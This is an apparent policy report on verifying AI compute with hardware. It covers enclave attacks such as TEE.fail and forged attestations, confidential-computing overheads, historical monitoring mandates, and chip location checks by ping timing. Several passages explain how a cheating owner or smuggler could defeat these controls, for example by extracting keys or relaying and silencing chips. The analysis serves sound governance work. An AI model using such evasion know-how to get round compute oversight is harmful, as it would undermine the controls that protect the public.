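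Secure enclaves have also failed against some attacks their makers promised to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that one such attack, Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host read the memory of SEV-SNP machines and forge their attestations. The attack relied on control of the host's firmware, which AMD's threat model already treats as untrusted.

### How much do enclaves slow AI down?

Nvidia's chips compute at almost full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data and commands that leave the chip, so its size depends on the software and on how much data the chips exchange.

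Three papers have measured inference (running a finished model) on a single chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

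| One chip | Workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral-7B inference | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B inference | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B inference | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B inference | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

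Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but these are percentages of the slower, confidential speed. The table gives losses as a percentage of the normal speed, which is the share an owner gives up. Wang and colleagues also found that the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so an operator who tested only a lightly loaded server would buy too few chips.

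Most of the slowdown in the B200 tests clearly came from software and can be avoided. The standard version of the program that serves the model has to wait for each piece of output to come back through the encrypted channel before continuing. The patched version handles this transfer in the background. The two tests used different models, so they don't isolate the patch's effect exactly.

Results for several chips vary even more:

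| Several chips | Workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200s | Inference, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Same model | About 3% less; 14% with short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training, 41-billion-parameter model | Each step takes 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Same model, with some lower-precision arithmetic | 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
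| Eight B200s | Training, 43-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" | 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Training suffers more than inference because the chips must constantly exchange and combine their results. The B200 measurements are a much better guide to the slowdown than earlier results because they were made on Nvidia's real system. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a far larger slowdown, but Nvidia had not yet released its software for confidential training on several chips, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own code. In their tests, training on four chips took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for the GPT-2-XL model, though sending the data in fewer, larger batches cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three.

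Forecasts of this performance loss have been both too high and too low. The emulation greatly overestimated the loss on the hardware that followed. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting the H100's fastest links would use about 3 percent of its computing power, but encrypted communication accounts for all of the 11 to 13 percent that training lost on the B200. The chips and the measures differ, but a three- or fourfold error in so basic a quantity is reason to be cautious about the other estimates for devices that nobody has built.

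If each training step takes 13 percent longer, a developer needs roughly 13 percent more chips to finish on the same date. By Petrie and Aarne's rough guide, developers would accept this increase only with high-level political backing. The 13 percent figure may be too low, since Asad and Grunseid, who reported it, work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures.

No one has published a measurement of how much confidential mode slows training across many servers, which is the figure a treaty on frontier AI would need most. The largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers, but all of these tests used a single server. In confidential mode, Nvidia's chips can't exchange data directly with the network card, so traffic between servers has to go through the main processors. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on that route to become the main bottleneck.

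### Why a cheating owner is a harder opponent

A hospital that rents an AI server to analyse patient records may worry that the cloud company's software or another customer could read them. The enclave protects against most of this, and the cloud company's guards, locks and reputation protect against the rest. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, distinguishes between encryption of the data, attestation of the software and custody of the machine, which buyers tend to confuse. Chipmakers supply encryption and attestation, but custody depends on whoever controls the building.

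Under a treaty, the suspect is whoever controls the building and employs its guards. An outsider attacking a server at Google would have to get equipment past several layers of security and back out again, with a good chance that somebody would notice or talk. A government attacking its own server would only have to hide from inspectors and its own whistleblowers.

Commercial enclaves are also built to stop a different kind of attack. They prevent a host from stealing the data of a customer, who writes the software inside. A cheating state owns the machine and writes the software, so it has no need to steal the data and only has to produce a false signature. Much of an enclave's engineering therefore protects the secrecy of data, which doesn't matter to the treaty partner. The partner needs signatures it can trust, and one stolen key can be enough to fake them.

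Tampering with thousands of chips one by one may also cost less than Ansari thinks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, TEE.fail took about 15 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours, or less than a year and a half of one person's work. Sealed enclosures would make this much slower, but today's AI servers don't have them. A cheater may not even need to touch every machine, because Chuang and colleagues were able to use a single stolen key to sign false reports for any processor. To catch this, a treaty partner would need a register of approved chips and a way to detect one key being used in two places.

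A state also has reason to distrust the chipmaker. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that users of today's enclaves have to trust that the maker designed and manufactured the chip as described and kept no copy of its secret key. The engineer at Ritual suspects that Intel and AMD do keep such keys, and that the US government could order them to hand some over. This is speculation, but a rival government would have to consider it. If the US could forge attestations with those keys, China would learn nothing from a clean report on an American data centre. Outsiders can't easily settle the question by inspection, because Nvidia's design is proprietary and highly complex, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing verification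 features built into AI chips.

These differences mean that fixes for commercial customers may not help treaty partners. Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The hospital would then know that its server was in Google's building and not in somebody's laboratory. Under a treaty, however, the suspected party would be the one signing, so the endorsement would be useful only if inspectors signed it after checking and sealing the machine.

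Enclaves can fall short against smugglers and companies as well as states, so commercial opponents deserve more attention. The equipment for the attack costs $1,000, which a small company can afford as easily as a government can. Fear of prosecution, or of an employee reporting the fraud, may now be a stronger barrier than the hardware.

### Can patches and inspections make up for this?

Defenders of enclaves can fairly reply that makers have fixed many of the flaws. AMD released fixes for the flaw described in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, which could have let a malicious host interfere with a protected machine. In October 2025 it disclosed another flaw that affected three generations of server chips, and Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists firmware updates for them. AMD also patched a physical attack, although it considered the attack out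 of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) dates the first fix to November 2025, nine months before the company announced the flaw.

This is a respectable record for a commercial product, but patches are less useful against an owner who wants to keep the flaw. The owner decides when to install an update, so the treaty partner has to reject reports from machines running old firmware. The partner's experts would also want to examine each update before accepting it, since a patch could add a back door. During that review, every machine covered by the treaty would have a known weakness. Some flaws, like the one behind TEE.fail, can't be patched.

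Inspectors could provide physical security against physical attacks on enclaves. Chuang and colleagues report that, in response to TEE.fail, several enclave users are adding checks that a machine is in a secure cloud building, or accepting only processors they know to be in safe places. This is sensible, but occasional visits are not enough. Inspections every 90 days would leave plenty of time for a 15-minute attack, and a stolen key may keep working after the server is reassembled. Seals or cameras would have to cover the machines all the time, with the enclave as one of several layers of security.

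Random re-checks of the declared work, which several of the proposals already include, would add another safeguard. But each extra operator who holds a model could leak it, so the computers that do the checking would need strict physical protection too.

A better enclave might reduce the need for all this. Bellemare proposes chips with open designs, so that outsiders could use a microscope to check the finished chip against its design. Each chip would derive its secret key from tiny, random variations in its circuits, so that not even the manufacturer would know it. Bellemare describes these ideas as research directions and expects them to take considerable time, if they are possible at all.

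### Do consoles and payment hardware prove that it can be done?

Game consoles are a popular counterexample, because their makers sell millions of them to people with a motive to hack them. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted hacking for more than ten years. It shows that a company with full control of a device's hardware and software can prevent ordinary owners from hacking it for a long time.

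Other consoles did worse. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and by early 2011 hackers had the keys that Sony used to approve software. Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017, and about 13 months later researchers published a flaw that Nintendo could not patch on consoles it had already sold. Unlike server enclaves, some phone enclaves are meant to resist physical attack, but Bellemare notes that researchers have broken those too.

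Console makers also have an easier task. They need to stop piracy from becoming cheap and convenient, so an attack that destroys half the consoles it is tried on, or that needs a laboratory, hardly matters to them. They can ban modified consoles from online play, too. A state trying to defeat AI governance hardware would pay for the laboratory and accept the loss of chips. It would not publish its method, so the lack of a public break for a console may show only that hobbyists failed.

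Payment hardware is closer to what a treaty needs, because its designers do expect physical attacks. The sealed devices that store banks' cryptographic keys have the best record of any product discussed here. But in 2001 researchers at Cambridge University extracted keys from one of IBM's earlier models through a flaw in its banking software, without opening the enclosure. Cheaper devices have been less secure. In 2008 another Cambridge team defeated the tamper protection on two certified card terminals that were common in British shops.

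Banks can tolerate such failures because the losses from fraud are financial. They limit transactions, watch for unusual spending and refund victims. A government that discovers its rival has secretly trained a dangerous model has no comparable way to limit or recover the loss.

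## What happened when governments ordered monitoring systems that did not yet exist?

Governments have several times written laws and treaties that relied on unproven monitoring or safety equipment. The five programmes below are included because they resemble proposals for AI governance hardware. They can show how such mandates succeed or fail, but not how often, because they are not a random sample and well-documented programmes tend to be the ones that ran into trouble.

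| Programme | Original date | What happened | Early cost figure | Later cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced radiation monitors, US | Purchases from 2006 to 2011 | Cancelled in 2011 | $2–3 billion | Over $280 million spent |
| Scanning US-bound containers abroad | July 2012 | Repeatedly postponed | $185 million in federal money to 2012 | $12–32 billion over ten years |
| Positive train control, US | December 2015 | Finished in December 2020 | $9.5–13.2 billion over 20 years | About $15 billion to install |
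| Smart-meter gateways, Germany | 2017 | Began in 2020, stalled in 2021, relaunched in 2023 | Annual fees capped by law | No single total |
| Nuclear test-ban monitoring network | 1998 at the earliest | About 90 percent complete | No budget in the treaty | About $1 billion |

### Radiation monitors that failed in the field

In 2002 the United States began installing radiation monitors at its ports and border crossings. Trucks drive between large detectors, which can pick up radiation but cannot identify its source. Cat litter and granite are radioactive enough to set them off. When that happens, an officer has to check the truck again, partly with a handheld device. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began developing the advanced spectroscopic portal, which was supposed to distinguish harmless cargo like this from bomb material.

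GAO reported that DHS signed contracts in July 2006 for $1.2 billion of the new monitors over five years. DHS began testing the monitors made under those contracts seven months later. Congress, worried about their cost and performance, barred full-scale purchases until DHS could certify a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". DHS did not define that phrase until July 2008, two years after signing the contracts. One criterion was that the new monitors had to reduce second inspections of trucks carrying only naturally radioactive goods by at least 80 percent compared with the old ones.

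GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes what happened when customs officers tried the monitors at working ports and border crossings:

| Field test | Result |
|---|---|
| January–February 2009 | More trucks sent for a second check than with the old monitors; officers stopped the test after about two weeks |
| July–August 2009 | 70 percent fewer trucks sent, short of the required 80 percent; most of the alarms falsely indicated bomb material |
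| October–November 2010 | Failed six of ten criteria, although DHS now wanted the monitors only for second checks |

The improvement between the first two tests came from software that raised the level of radiation needed to trigger an alarm. A higher threshold leads to fewer alarms, but it can also make a detector miss more radioactive material.

In the second test, a monitor shut down without alerting the officer. The old monitors were running alongside it, so no truck went unchecked, but in normal use the officer would have waved cargo through unscreened. In the third test, the monitors sometimes would not turn on in the morning, and direct sunlight interfered with them at certain times of day. False alarms backed up so much traffic that officers had to suspend testing.

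DHS told Congress in October 2011 that it was cancelling the programme. One reason it gave was that trucks could not keep to the average of two miles per hour that the design required. Officials could not show GAO any analysis supporting this claim, and the head of the responsible office later said that trucks managed that speed at state weigh stations. The monitors might therefore have worked somewhere, though they clearly did not suit a busy port.

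According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008), the official cost estimate for the whole portal-monitor project, covering both old and new types, also rose, from $399–484 million in February 2003 to $2.1 billion in March 2008. Much of the increase came from expanding the project and switching to a more expensive machine, which is not cost growth in the strict sense. But the estimated price of one standard new monitor, including installation, rose 39 percent in under two years, from about $576,400 to $800,000.

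GAO estimated that the project would cost $3.1 billion. The official figure left out maintenance, which GAO put at about $1 billion, and covered only eight years, although the monitors should last about ten. Officials said the government's budget software did not accept more than eight.

The cancellation wasted money but did not interrupt scanning at the border. Maurer and Aloise (2012), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, told Congress that DHS had spent more than $280 million on development and testing, and that the first tests had not been rigorous enough. Meanwhile, the department had kept installing the old monitors, which were scanning nearly all the cargo arriving by truck and in sea containers.

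The old monitors then proved better than expected. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) found that they could last until at least 2030 with proper maintenance, and that new alarm settings made them better at ignoring harmless cargo. DHS still wanted better monitors for some ports, so it decided to buy enhanced commercial models. HSToday reported that by February 2022 this smaller programme was more than three years late and that tests had produced more nuisance alarms than planned.

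### A deadline for scanning every container

In August 2007, Congress passed a more ambitious mandate that barred sea containers from entering the United States from 1 July 2012 unless a foreign port had scanned them with both a radiation detector and an imaging machine. In January 2007, a supporter had promised the House that large ports would comply within three years and small ones within five (Congressional Record, 2007).

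In 2006 Congress called for a pilot project, with full deployment to follow once DHS found that the technology met certain conditions, such as a low rate of false alarms and no serious harm to trade. The 2007 law instead set a deadline for full deployment and made similar conditions grounds for delay. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* lets DHS postpone the deadline by two years, any number of times, if it certifies that at least two of six problems exist.

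The pilot began in October 2007, two months after the law passed. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) found that none of the participating ports had scanned 100 percent of their US-bound containers. Three small ports, which together shipped less than 3 percent of all US-bound containers, scanned between 54 and 86 percent of theirs. Two larger ports never kept their scanning rate above 5 percent. Hong Kong left the pilot after about 16 months, and Busan in South Korea allowed scanning in only one of its eight terminals.

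Some of the trouble was technical, including equipment breakdowns and poor images, but much of it came from the layout of the ports and the way cargo moves. A container that arrives by truck passes through a gate where someone can scan it, but one that moves from ship to ship may never do so.

The law also did not specify who would scan the containers or who would pay. The official estimate for the House bill allowed $185 million in federal money through 2012, and GAO reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, assumed that foreign ports would pay for the scanning systems. In practice, the US government paid most of the pilot's operating costs and had spent about $100 million by mid-2009 without finishing the work at any port.

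In 2016, CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated that compliance would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years for all 453 ports that load US-bound containers. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion. These totals include costs that the 2007 estimate had assigned to foreigners, so the ratio of the two estimates does not measure cost growth. Imaging every container after it reached a US port would add only $4 billion to $8 billion to current costs, but inspectors might find a bomb too late.

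By 2009, almost three years before the deadline, DHS had decided to exempt every foreign port. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reports that the department postponed the deadline in 2012, citing harm to trade and lack of space at ports. Two years later it called compliance "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*. DHS extended the deadline a third time in 2016. The requirement was still in the US Code in 2025, with its original date, and DHS has never enforced it.

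In the meantime, customs officers kept using shipping data to pick out the roughly 5 percent of containers that looked riskiest. They imaged those and checked nearly all the rest for radiation on arrival. This is a reasonable policy, but the mandate made it harder to carry out. GAO found that at one pilot port the scheme had made the foreign government less willing to help inspect high-risk containers under an existing agreement. The European Commission also warned that the European Union might demand the same scanning of American exports.

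Congress was less strict about vehicles at land borders. A law enacted in January 2021 called for plans to scan all of them by 2027, but CBO (2020) noted that the bill did not require the customs agency to meet that standard. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of passenger vehicles scanned rose from 2 to 8 percent and that of commercial vehicles from 16 to 27 percent, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). At that pace, it would take about 60 more years to reach 100 percent for passenger vehicles and about 27 for commercial ones.

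### Positive train control: five years late, but finished

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The law required the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains passing over wrongly set switches.

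Amtrak already used a version of the system on parts of its busiest route, but the hard part was making it work across a national network where one company's locomotives run on another's tracks. Every locomotive and stretch of line had to exchange data in a common format, over radio frequencies that the railways first had to acquire. The railways also needed thousands of antenna poles, and in 2013 federal regulators halted construction of the poles for about a year while working out how to review sites that might matter to Native American tribes.

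As the deadline approached, most railways were far from ready. Federal law allowed fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day, but large railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. Congress gave way in October 2015 and moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed all their equipment, secured their radio frequencies, trained their staff and begun using the system on part of their network.

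These conditions made the second deadline stricter than the first in one respect, because regulators could check each railway's progress before the end date. Only a few railways had finished by the end of 2018, but most of the others had done enough to qualify for more time. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it. The work had taken a little over 12 years instead of just over seven, or about 1.7 times as long as scheduled.

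In 2010, regulators estimated that the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on the discount rate. Industry figures for installation alone add up to about $15 billion. Regulators valued the safety benefits at less than $700 million, so Congress had not chosen this technology for its economic return.

During the delay, eight passengers died in 2015 when an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and three died in 2017 in a similar derailment at DuPont, Washington. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented both derailments. The finished system performs the four functions the law requires. It does not prevent most collisions at road crossings, but the law did not require that.

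### Germany's smart meters and the wait for certificates

Certification caused most of the delay in Germany. A 2016 law required larger electricity users to have a smart-meter gateway, a secure box that collects readings from a meter, encrypts them and controls who receives them. Installation was to begin in 2017 with customers using more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The law capped what customers would pay, for example at €100 a year for a household using 6,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

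The obligation would take effect only once the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had found that suitable gateways from at least three independent manufacturers were on the market. Each model needed a security certificate covering its design, production and delivery, since someone might tamper with it on the way to the customer. The three-manufacturer rule was meant to keep electricity companies from depending on one supplier, but it also added a year to the wait, because the BSI issued the first certificate in December 2018 and the third in December 2019.

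The obligation took effect in February 2020, three years late. In March 2021 a court in Münster provisionally suspended it after a company that sold competing equipment argued that the gateways the BSI had certified did not meet all the legal requirements. The court agreed that they fell short on interoperability, the ability to work with other devices and systems. Parliament amended the law that summer to protect the gateways already installed, and the BSI withdrew its original order in 2022.

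A new German law in May 2023 dropped the three-manufacturer rule and let companies install certified gateways immediately and add functions later through software updates. It set a target of 20 percent of the compulsory installations by the end of 2025 and 95 percent by the end of 2030. While waiting to install gateways, companies had already fitted millions of digital meters that could not communicate. At the end of 2024, only a low single-digit percentage of all the country's metering points had a gateway.

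The German case is the closest of the five to a guarantee processor, since both involve a secure device that inspects data and reports on it under rules set by law. But the German device was much easier to certify than a guarantee processor would be. It handles only a small volume of meter readings, it mainly has to resist criminals and hackers, and one government wrote the standard and ran the certification.

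### A network built for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world:

| Method | Stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
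| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could have entered into force as early as September 1998, and its monitoring network was supposed to be ready by then. The network could not have met that date, but this did not matter because the treaty has still not taken effect. All 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification. The network has grown anyway, and after close to 30 years and roughly $1 billion, about 90 percent of it meets the treaty organisation's standards.

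The network works well. In October 2006, with barely half its stations in place, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion. The network also detected all five later tests. In 2012, the US National Academy of Sciences judged that monitoring had improved greatly over the previous decade and could reliably detect explosions well below a kiloton in most of the world.

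Seismic monitoring can miss small nuclear tests. Stations did not detect the very small explosions that India announced on 13 May 1998, and a country could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. US senators cited doubts about verification among their reasons for rejecting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

The network's designers had an unusual amount of practice. An international group of scientists had been working on seismic monitoring since 1976 and ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which countries exchanged real data. Diplomats therefore had good evidence of what such a network could do when they wrote the list of stations into the treaty. AI governance may not have as much time. Ansari argues that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer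 than it takes to develop the hardware.

The network's success is also less encouraging for AI than it seems. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so the treaty organisation could detect North Korea's tests without any stations there. A cheater cannot tamper with sensors abroad, but most AI governance hardware would have to sit inside the suspect's own data centre.

### Nuclear warheads and the problem of trusting the device

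Equipment for confirming nuclear warheads has the opposite difficulty, because it has to operate close to secret information. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, the inspecting country will want proof that the object in a container is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could provide it, but detailed measurements would also reveal the weapon's design, which the host country will not allow.

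Engineers proposed an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The light indicates whether the object passes a few checks, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes but never used them to verify weapons material. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, let inspectors use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

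The technical obstacle was that both sides had to trust the same box for different reasons, though political will also ran out. The host needed to know that the box would not leak secrets, and the inspectors needed to know that it would not show a green light for a fake warhead. The inspectors would suspect a hidden switch in a box supplied by the host, and the host would suspect a hidden recorder in one supplied by the inspectors. Once the box had measured a real warhead, the host would never let the inspectors take the box home to examine.

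Random selection solves part of this problem. The host supplies two identical boxes, and a coin toss decides which one measures the warhead. The inspectors take the other apart. If the host has rigged one box, the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of taking that one apart. If the host rigs one box in each of five rounds, the chance that they never take apart a rigged box falls to about 3 percent (0.5^5).

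This helps only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged box. A malicious change inside a modern chip can be almost impossible to find. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 used in the Apple II home computer. Its makers had no reason to rig it for warhead inspections decades later, and it is simple enough for experts to examine under a microscope.

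Old chips can handle a radiation detector's output but not the traffic of an AI data centre, so a guarantee processor would need modern chips, made in a factory that at least one side does not control. As with warhead inspection devices, both sides would have reason to distrust it. The host would fear that it leaks model weights, and the inspectors would fear that it hides a training run. After about three decades of intermittent work on the warhead devices, no treaty has relied on one to confirm that a warhead is real.

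### What separated the successes from the failures

Five cases cannot isolate a cause, because the programmes differed in too many ways. They do rule out some simple explanations.

| Programme | Were the requirements settled early? | Realistic tests before the main commitment? | Pressure to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation monitors | No, two years after the contracts | No, but before full purchase | Congress withheld purchase money |
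| Container scanning | Yes for the task, no for who would do it | No | A trade ban that DHS could waive |
| Positive train control | Yes | Only for earlier versions | Fines, and later a list of milestones |
| Smart-meter gateways | In part; a court found a mismatch | Certification, but little large-scale use | None until certification |
| Test-ban network | Yes | Yes, in three trials | None |

A deadline with penalties was neither necessary nor sufficient. The test-ban network had no deadline or penalties. The container law threatened the harshest penalty, barring unscanned cargo, but nobody believed the government would impose it, because a ban would have hurt American importers and consumers as much as the foreign ports that had failed to act. The railways' first deadline failed for a similar reason.

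Smaller penalties aimed at the organisations doing the work seem more credible. After 2015, a railway that missed a milestone faced fines and lost its claim to extra time, so the government could punish it without stopping the trains. The railways also owned most of the tracks and locomotives, whereas DHS had no authority over foreign ports, however good its scanners were.

Clear requirements fit the pattern better. Both programmes that worked had a specific task from the start. One had to prevent four kinds of accident, and the other had to run a listed set of stations. But early requirements have to be achievable, and the German law shows that a detailed standard can itself cause delay if certification no longer matches the law.

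Realistic testing did not always lead to success, nor should it be expected to. The field tests of the radiation monitors came late because officials had hurried the programme, but they prevented DHS from spending billions of dollars on machines that did not work at ports. The department's review of the failure drew 32 lessons, including to move to the next stage when the equipment passes its tests rather than on a scheduled date. That advice conflicts with a fixed legal deadline, and the railways' milestones are the only example here of a reasonable compromise.

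When the equipment was late, none of these governments shut down the activity they wanted to monitor. Trains kept running, containers kept arriving and German households kept using electricity. Customs officers could fall back on older monitors and risk scores, which guarded against much of the same danger, but on many lines the railways had only ordinary signals and drivers. An AI treaty with late hardware would be closer to the railways' situation if its parties had no other way to check on each other.

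## Is chip location checking ready to be required by law?

Location verification needs little or no new hardware, and the US Congress is deciding whether to require it for exported AI chips. The checks are ready to provide leads on smuggled chips, but they can't yet prove that a chip is where its owner says it is, because they rely on a secret key that someone who has the chip might be able to extract.

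### How a ping limits distance

Engineers call the timed challenge from a trusted server a ping. Light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in the glass fibre that carries most internet traffic. A round trip of ten milliseconds allows five in each direction, so a chip that replies over fibre in that time is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server:

greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

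Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a ping works by ruling out places too far away for a signal to get there and back in the measured time. The chip is usually much nearer than that limit, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose a reseller declares that a chip is in Singapore but has shipped it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a trusted server in Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return by fibre, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The reseller can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back.

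A cautious regulator would allow for cheating. A cheater could use a radio or satellite link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so the safe limit for ten milliseconds is 1,500 kilometres. The regulator should also not deduct the chip's usual computing time. If it deducted five milliseconds and the cheater found a way to answer in one, the chip could seem 400 kilometres nearer than it was.

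If a chip in Singapore takes 30 milliseconds to reply, perhaps because of a congested connection, its honest owner cannot show that it is outside China. Putting servers close to the data centres solves this, and how close they need to be depends on geography. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to confirm that a chip is outside China. CSET puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to an uncertainty of a third of a millisecond in the round trip.

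All of this assumes that only the chip can sign the reply. A smuggler who copies the chip's key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore can pass every check while the chip is used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access could extract such keys. The TEE.fail attack gives some reason to worry, although it extracted an Intel processor's key, not an Nvidia chip's.

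Location checks have one advantage over the attestation that TEE.fail defeated. If the regulator registers a separate key for every chip, the smuggler has to extract every key. But that may cost little compared with what the chips are worth. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If each key took an hour to extract, 8,000 of them would take about four years of one person's work.

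Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but small tests can't rule out rare errors. Even if a test identified 100 out of 100 chips correctly, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would mean 3,000 mistakes across 100,000 chips.

### What CSET found

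The most thorough assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. Feldgoise described its results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from known cases.

CSET compared five families of methods:

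| Method | How it locates a chip | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's equipment | No |
| Geolocation | Satellite positioning, the layout of nearby networks, or pings | Only pings |

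The criteria were that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Every method that failed fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Accuracy alone is not enough. Satellite positioning is much more precise than timing a ping, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates ping timing as harder to fake.

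CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is plausible because inspecting 500 data centres once a year at $20,000 a visit would cost $10 million, and inspecting them twice a year would double that, while a server can send a ping every hour at almost no cost.

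Because the scenarios all come from one model, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the model's assumption about how easily smugglers can defeat a ping is wrong, every scenario shares the error. CSET itself says pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. It would initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

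Cost growth is a minor risk for a software-only scheme. IAPS estimates that one would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That sum can hardly cover the investigators who would pursue the leads, but even if the cost rose tenfold and fell on 100,000 chips, it would come to only $100 each. The chips in the Russian case were worth about $37,500 each, so this would raise the price by around 0.3 percent, well below the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne think AI developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances.

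False alarms are a bigger one. Most smugglers would probably not bother to steal keys and would simply keep their chips from answering. But chips also go silent because they are broken, in storage or switched off. Suppose there are a million registered chips abroad and 1 percent of the honest ones are silent for innocent reasons:

| Diverted chips, all silent | Honest chips that are silent | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
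|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 9,980 | 17% |

The leads from these checks would therefore go from excellent to poor as smuggling became rare. Investigators could partly compensate by looking for large batches of chips from one buyer that fail the check together, since a few thousand chips rarely break down at once.

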